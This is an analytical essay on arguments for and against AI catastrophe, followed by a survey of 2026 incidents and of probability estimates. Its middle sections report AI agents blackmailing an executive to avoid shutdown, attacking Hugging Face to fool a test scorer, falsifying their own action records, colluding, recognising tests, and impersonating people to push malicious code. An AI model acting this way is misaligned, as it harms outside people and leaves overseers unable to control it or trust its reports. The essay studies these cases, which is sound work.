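The philosophers' objections apply however well companies behave. In a 2021 paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reduced the usual argument for AI catastrophe to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. They claimed that "intelligence" means something different in each premise.

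In the first premise, "intelligence" has to mean general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a much higher level, because only a system with all of them would escape our control. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ethics and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. According to the objection, a system with that ability would realise that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal. A system without it would lack the general intelligence that makes the first premise plausible.

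The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would have only that goal as a standard for comparing it with another. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by considering which choice leads to more paperclips. It could understand human ethics perfectly and have no reason to act on them.

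Häggström sees one way humanity might escape this danger, but it requires three contested philosophical claims to all be true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to obey them. He doubts this combination but thinks everyone should give it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if all three claims are true, humanity might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might replace people with something that feels more of it.

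This answers the charge of a double meaning, because a system can be generally intelligent and still use all its abilities for one goal. But it doesn't show that real systems will have one fixed goal guiding everything they do. Häggström concedes that his defence is slightly circular here, since the possibility of stable goals is part of the theory he is defending. People mostly lack such goals, and AI systems that learn from human writing may lack them too.

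### What a rational agent would seek

J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* concerns the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out what it would probably do. He finds that the agent will tend to leave less to chance, to keep its desires from changing, and to prefer options that give it more choices later. He finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as improving itself or acquiring resources, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

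How strongly an agent tends to keep its options open depends on how one describes the situation. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. By the same reasoning, an agent would usually prefer to keep running if shutting down counted as one outcome and running offered a choice among several. But an agent may also care about what happens after it is switched off, and people could do many different things then. Counted that way, shutting down leads to many outcomes too, although the agent could no longer choose among them.

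The best reply to Gallow's argument is that nobody expects AI systems to have random desires. Companies want systems that carry out long and ambitious projects, and money, computing power and continued operation help with most of those. Also, an agent that resists changes to its desires will resist correction, which is already a large part of the problem. Gallow's argument still weakens the view that the danger follows from the nature of rationality. The case for expecting catastrophe has to rest on what companies train systems to do, as it mostly does in Carlsmith's version.

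The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related objection to what are known as power-seeking theorems. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible reward functions (the rules used to score a system's results) is one that keeps more options open. Thorstad argues that theorems like this don't show that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. The theorem is about most possible reward functions, but training doesn't pick among them at random. It also describes perfect strategies, which training rarely finds. And an agent can keep its options open without taking power from people, as a robot in a maze does.

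A defender can answer that the theorem was only meant to show that an agent can seek power without any special desire for it. That is correct, but it makes the theorem more an illustration of the worry than evidence for it. This does little to weaken Carlsmith's argument, because his prediction is empirical.

### Whether self-improvement would speed up

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* argues that self-improving systems would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people only under implausible assumptions about growth. Good ideas become harder to find, and the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the density of computer chips has grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s. The slowest part of the work also tends to stall progress, and physics limits how small and fast chips can become.

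Some simple arithmetic shows what the dispute is about. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that whenever their capability doubles, the amount of research doubles too. Let q be the factor by which each doubling requires more research than the one before. Each doubling then takes q/2 times as long as the last:

T(next) = (q / 2) × T(last).

If q is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7, and the total never exceeds four years however many doublings follow. If q is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing. So ideas can become harder to find while progress accelerates, provided that q stays below 2. Thorstad's chip example fits this, since an 18-fold increase over roughly 20 doublings makes q only about 1.15.

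His point about bottlenecks is stronger. Research also takes computing power, experiments and sometimes factories, and these don't double just because the researchers become cleverer. If a doubling of capability increased useful research by only 10%, each doubling would take 1.15/1.10 times as long as the last, and progress would slow down even with q at 1.15. Nobody knows the right figures for advanced AI. Thorstad's argument is therefore a good reason to reject confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but not to rule one out. It weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case much more than Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith's six premises don't require an intelligence explosion.

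### LeCun's doubts about language models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that language models, the systems behind chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence. Developers train them mainly to predict the next word in a text. LeCun says that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that these systems lack a proper model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan.

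He has also argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each word has a 1% chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, a 100-word answer stays on course 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 37%, and a 1,000-word answer almost never does. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because newer models often backtrack after an error.

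Such doubts have a poor record. In 2022 LeCun predicted that no model trained on text alone, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Some critics went further and claimed that language models could only rearrange what people had already written. Against this claim, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites OpenAI's 2026 announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

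A larger claim followed in the autumn. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had used the company's Claude model to help find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats it as established. He reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic has cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Such a check is strong evidence if the code states the right theorem, but it would be wise to wait for mathematicians outside the company to confirm the proof. Even if it turns out to be flawed, the view that language models can't do original work no longer holds in mathematics.

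LeCun may still be right that machines will need other methods to understand the physical world. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers and wrong ones hurt nobody. But if he is right, the danger comes later, from different machines. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, describes his separate reasons for thinking that danger manageable. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Both reasons depend on defenders having AI that is loyal and about as good as the attacker's.

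### Whether anyone could test the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the belief in AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what hypothesis its supporters were testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, is similarly dismissive in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. He calls AI extinction "a made-up risk" that comes mainly from science fiction and is about as worrying as an alien landing, even though he has suggested that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence.

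People can test the claims behind the argument that AI could cause human extinction, even though they can't run an experiment on extinction itself. They can check whether systems exploit flaws in how they are scored, behave differently when given signs that nobody is watching, or resist being switched off. Kaplan's comparison with aliens is therefore a poor one, because people can examine AI systems in a laboratory, unlike aliens.

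Andreessen's charge is fair against people who count every result in their favour. If an AI system misbehaves in a test, they call it dangerous, and if it behaves well, they say it is hiding its intentions. Probability theory forbids this. For any hypothesis H and any test result E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

A person's credence in catastrophe before a test must equal the average of the credences she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose her credence is 10%, and she thinks a system is equally likely to pass or fail. If a failure would raise her credence to 16%, a pass must lower it to 4%. If she thinks a deceptive system would also behave well, she should expect a pass, and seeing one should still lower her credence a little.

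The normal-technology thesis has a similar weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find it almost tautological and that parts of it may eventually need revision. But they have also made specific predictions and admitted which ones were wrong.

Koçak and colleagues help explain why tests of present systems persuade so few people. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk on the podcast, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about current facts. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, agreed on the state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.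 The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample, but the result fits the AI Futures Project's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor well.

### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that says its product might destroy the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that enthusiasts and doomsayers both proclaim the technology's immense power. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts and confine its critics to the role of sceptic. An article from the University of Sydney adds that talk of an agent "going rogue" blames the technology. In its view, the break-in at Hugging Face showed a gross security failure at OpenAI.

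The newsletter Big Technology replies that warnings are terrible marketing because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. It says the risk is impossible to quantify, but argues that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear it. It acknowledges that speaking out can benefit individuals, who may get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups.

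That is a good answer to the accusation that the warnings are a sales trick, but a less complete answer to Prospect's suggestion that the industry's leaders now believe their own myth. Sincere people can be wrong, and people who spend their lives building something tend to overrate its importance. A warning that invites regulation also isn't always against a company's interest, because the largest companies could benefit if smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

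However, the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe is much older than the AI companies. Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI can reasonably ignore their employees' opinions, but to reject Carlsmith's argument they would still have to find a mistake in its premises.

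## What AI systems have done so far, and what it shows

Two claims in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe are about things people can already observe. One is that AI systems sometimes pursue goals their developers didn't want them to have, and the other is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The evidence on both grew a great deal in 2026, and most of the remaining dispute is about how to interpret it.

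### Experiments with an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email for an invented company and could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, although nobody had told it to protect itself. This shows that a model can choose a harmful means to an end without being told to do harm. The 96% figure isn't an estimate of how often a model would blackmail people in real offices, because the researchers deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

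The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the model behaved badly only because its testers seemed to want it to. It also means that a good test result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model has recognised the test.

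Testers have started to measure that problem directly. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave four Claude models safety research to do and a credible opportunity to undermine it quietly. In some runs, the testers checked whether a model would start the sabotage itself. In others, they wrote the beginning of the sabotage as if the model had done it, then checked whether the model would continue. They also checked whether the models could tell the inserted text from their own, because recognizing it would reveal the test.

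### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, because the flaw the agent had to exploit could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these exercises looked for ways to cheat and, while doing so, found one another.

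*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote it for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

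Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early press reports had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but they had worked out how to produce those within hours. They believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the agents could have just handed in their answers.

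The agents also organised themselves. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. When the attack began, more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the shared message board quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the results would be useful to everyone and were generally inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

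At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators read aimed to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that the agents nearly always aimed to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also relied heavily on the written reasoning of the agents under study, which may not fully explain why those agents behaved as they did. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which matter a great deal here.

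### The British tests

On 28 July, two weeks after the attack ended, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its own testing systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing seven models in a hacking exercise, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

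The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs between them. These differences should be read with caution. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine Mythos runs were not independent of one another, and finding no cases in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 7%.

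The agent may not have known it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, "is genuinely real", but the agent apparently also concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise. That mistake would make a person less culpable, but it wouldn't have reduced the danger to the maintainer.

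Anthropic disclosed in the same week that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

### A growing list of incidents

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described six further cases under a new reporting scheme. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four others, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover them. California sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI's internal investigation found at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to Volný's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, a Czech report on the suit. OpenAI disputes the state's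 account.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives a much larger number, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many times agents ran and what the investigators count as an incident. People also blame agents for things they probably didn't do. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority suffered outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no evidence for it. The reported causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

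### Early warning, or test-gaming and poor security

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one we get. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned about AI for many years, as saying that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, since the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

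The theory of accidental harm predicts much of what these agents did. Their developers wanted them to practise hacking inside a closed environment, but the agents pursued a passing score instead. To get it, they sought access, information and allies, which are useful for almost any goal. They also tried to hide evidence from the mechanism that judged them, and nobody had told them to do any of this.

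The more sceptical explanation is that training had taught the agents to pass tests by any available means, and that people then gave them impossible tests behind weak barriers. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and that it behaved rather cautiously.

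There is also plenty of evidence of poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its tests as they ran, and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone.

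Impossible tasks are a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. In October the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task, obtaining official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account, reports that about 40 of them probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI for confidential information, and that some posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. The result suggests that an impossible task and repeated orders not to give up are enough to produce this behaviour. But AISI found that some of its agents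 misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The two explanations overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. An agent that has learned to chase a score by any means has learned the wrong goal. The boat in Carlsmith's example, which drove in circles for points, was a harmless early case. Better barriers would not have changed what the agents were trying to do, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

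The explanations have different implications for much more capable agents. If the agents' goals end with the test, a stronger agent will cheat more skilfully and then stop, but if training is producing goals that extend further, it could have a reason to keep what it has gained. The evidence so far favours the first explanation, since nobody has reported that the agents were trying to secure lasting power, and most of the activity stopped when their runs ended or Hugging Face cut off their access. That explanation fits less well with the fact that some agents sacrificed their own scores for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. They may have learned a general habit of cooperation, which is welcome in most settings but can be harmful when the group is attacking somebody.

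OpenAI lost control of its agents, if a temporary loss counts. For several days it could not stop them, because it detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It then halted the tests. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable systems can have unwanted goals and act on them, but much weaker evidence that such systems could take power and keep it.

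### Whether developers can repair the fault

This behaviour is much less alarming if developers can train it away. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an attempt to do so, after a model trained for long tasks took kinds of unwanted actions that the usual tests had not caught. This happened during limited use inside the company. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to do better, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests were followed by safer behaviour in real use, which matters because a model could learn to pass the tests without becoming safer in use.

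This is encouraging, but it is the company's account of its own product and concerns faults that people had already noticed. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The behaviour behind that attack had been developing in OpenAI's research environment since May.

Fixing one fault in an AI system can also introduce another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent whose context had been reset had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

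A deeper worry is that developers might train away only the visible signs of a bad goal. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but discussed the cheating openly in their written reasoning. One explanation they suggest is that OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning, so the agents had never learned to be careful about it. Monitors that read the reasoning are therefore useful for now. If a company began to punish bad reasoning directly, the model's reasoning might look better while its aims stayed the same.

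### Two years of progress in one

How long developers have to make such repairs depends partly on how fast AI improves. Until recently, the evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development came almost entirely from the companies. Anthropic said that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The company's automation index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Neither figure measures the speed of progress, because a company could have AI write all its code and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

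Anthropic has set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. The company plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place before reaching it. In a risk report in August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

Anthropic also invited METR to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central measurement, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taking other evidence and uncertainties into account, METR estimates that the overall pace is about twice as fast,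 with a range from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants.

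### How far to trust the measurement

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic has probably already crossed its threshold. METR's range includes 2 but extends well below it, so the true value could be above or below the threshold. The benchmarks also cover tasks that are easy to score, which are the easiest to train AI on, so progress in choosing good research questions may be slower.

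Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because, as Mowshowitz points out, it depends on models Anthropic hasn't released, though he believes the result. With only the public models, a person could still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

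Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the arrangement. He notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that the report appeared about two weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. An AI company about to sell shares does have a reason to welcome news that its product is improving twice as fast. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's reassuring conclusion about automated research. METR's findings therefore deserve some weight, about as much as any careful observer's, but less than a result that others have reproduced.

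Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is the report's most striking number but also one of its weakest, because it comes from informal polls and interviews. METR itself objected to a staff survey in May, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People may compare themselves with how they would do today's tasks by hand, when without AI they would have chosen different tasks.

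Still, a large gain for individual researchers is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a twofold pace understates what AI is doing, because AI assistance speeds up the research work without supplying more chips or data. A common way to write this is

g = R^a × C^(1 − a),

where g is the pace of progress, R the amount of effective research work, C the computing power available for experiments, and a number between 0 and 1 that gives the importance of research work. If a is one half and C stays the same, R has to become four times as large for the pace to double. If the staff are right about the factor of 12, a pace of 2 implies that a is only about 0.28. Linch presents this as a reason for alarm, since it means that AI is contributing more than the headline suggests. But it also gives sceptics an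 argument. The smaller a is, the less each further gain in research work will add.

### Whether the process would feed itself

Whether faster research would turn into an explosion depends on how large each gain in AI is compared with the one before it. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a model of whether the feedback between AI gains and faster research could sustain itself.

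Suppose, as a simplification, that every improvement in AI leads through faster research to a further improvement f times as large. An initial gain of 10% then grows to

10% × (1 + f + f² + ...) = 10% / (1 − f),

provided that f is below 1. If f is 0.5, the total is 20%. If f is 0.9, it is 100%, which would feel dramatic to anybody living through it but would still come to an end. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. METR's measurement shows that f is above zero. Nobody has shown that it reaches 1. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but bottlenecks may not show up until a company runs into them.

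As of late November, nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete loop of recursive self-improvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of the technical work, reserves that term for changes that a system keeps and that help it make the next change. A model that thinks longer about one problem but is unchanged afterwards doesn't qualify. Some agents now rewrite the software and tools around them. One raised its score on a programming benchmark from 60% to 85.6% while its underlying model stayed the same. In another experiment, a fairly small model edited its own internal numbers and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, improving for eight rounds in a row. Even smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

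In one study of AI systems that change themselves, checking the results took about 75% to 94% of the cost, according to Huxiu. This is a serious obstacle because such a system has to find out whether each change was an improvement, and better ideas don't automatically reduce the cost of checking. People also remain heavily involved in ordinary software development. AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with very little human interaction.

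Forecasts go well beyond these results. In late September, a paper by more than 20 researchers tentatively extrapolated that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Rachel Steratore of RAND said in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare. Preparing is sensible even if f turns out to be well below 1, because even doubling the pace of progress would halve the time available to test each new level of capability.

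### What would change people's minds

AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Sceptics would have more reason to worry if agents in ordinary use began taking unauthorised actions on tasks they could solve, despite clear instructions not to. They would have still more reason if agents kept their access after a task was over or deceived people to avoid being retrained, because either would be hard to explain as gaming a test.

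People who already expect catastrophe should become less worried if more capable models misbehaved less often in tests that outsiders designed and the models did not recognise as tests. The cause of the misbehaviour also matters. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would remove it. If investigators traced the July attack to one faulty way of scoring agents, and later models trained without it stopped behaving like this, the attack would look like an ordinary engineering fault. It would look much more like what Carlsmith fears if the behaviour came back under several different training methods.

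In September, Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Testers can check part of this prediction on simulated networks whose defenders also have AI. If agents were still failing in these tests in the autumn of 2027, he would have been wrong about how soon this could happen, though not necessarily about the danger.

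The next few public models should show fairly soon whether the faster pace of research has lasted. At 1.9 times the old rate, each year brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace, so the gap between the two trends grows by 11 months a year. If the new models return to the old trend, the acceleration was temporary or the internal scores were misleading. If they stay on the faster trend, the view that there was only a single jump at Mythos will be very hard to defend. The evidence for a self-sustaining process would be stronger if the pace kept rising while computing power grew no faster than before, and if AI systems chose their own research questions and achieved each round of improvement with fewer resources than the last.

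## How much the probability estimates are worth

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely discuss such figures. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief about something that has never happened. Its worth depends on what question he was answering and whether anyone can answer it reliably.

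### The main estimates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian account of that survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses.

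In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

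In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and argument. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers of a larger panel in May and June 2026. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public.

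Individuals have given estimates in interviews and online posts. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, quotes Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Estimate | Reported by |
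|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 2023 | 11 worried participants, 11 sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
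| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | The same | None given | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | The summit's organisers |
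| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2025 | Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| September 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
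| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% | SMARTmania |

The highest median in the table is about 200 times the lowest. Part of that gap is real disagreement about AI, and part comes from differences in the questions and in who was asked.

### How wording changes the answer

The group of 22 defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse of civilisation that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below a trillion dollars, for a million years. AI systems ruling over eight billion well-fed people would not count, though that could well count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys. One reader of the study, whose views were otherwise close to those of the worried group, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. One respondent at the 2026 summit also put the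 chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Other surveys count much smaller harms as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a loss of over $100 billion as an example of a catastrophic result, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina exceeded. By that standard, the 272 experts who ranked competitive dynamics among the worst AI risks also judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030.

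Time spans matter just as much. If Hubinger's 10% per decade continued unchanged until 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. He may well not believe that, because the danger could be concentrated in the years when people first build superintelligence. But some respondents seem to pay little attention to dates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median was 5% both when the question had no time limit and when it covered the next 100 years, according to figures in IFLScience, which mistakenly calls them means.

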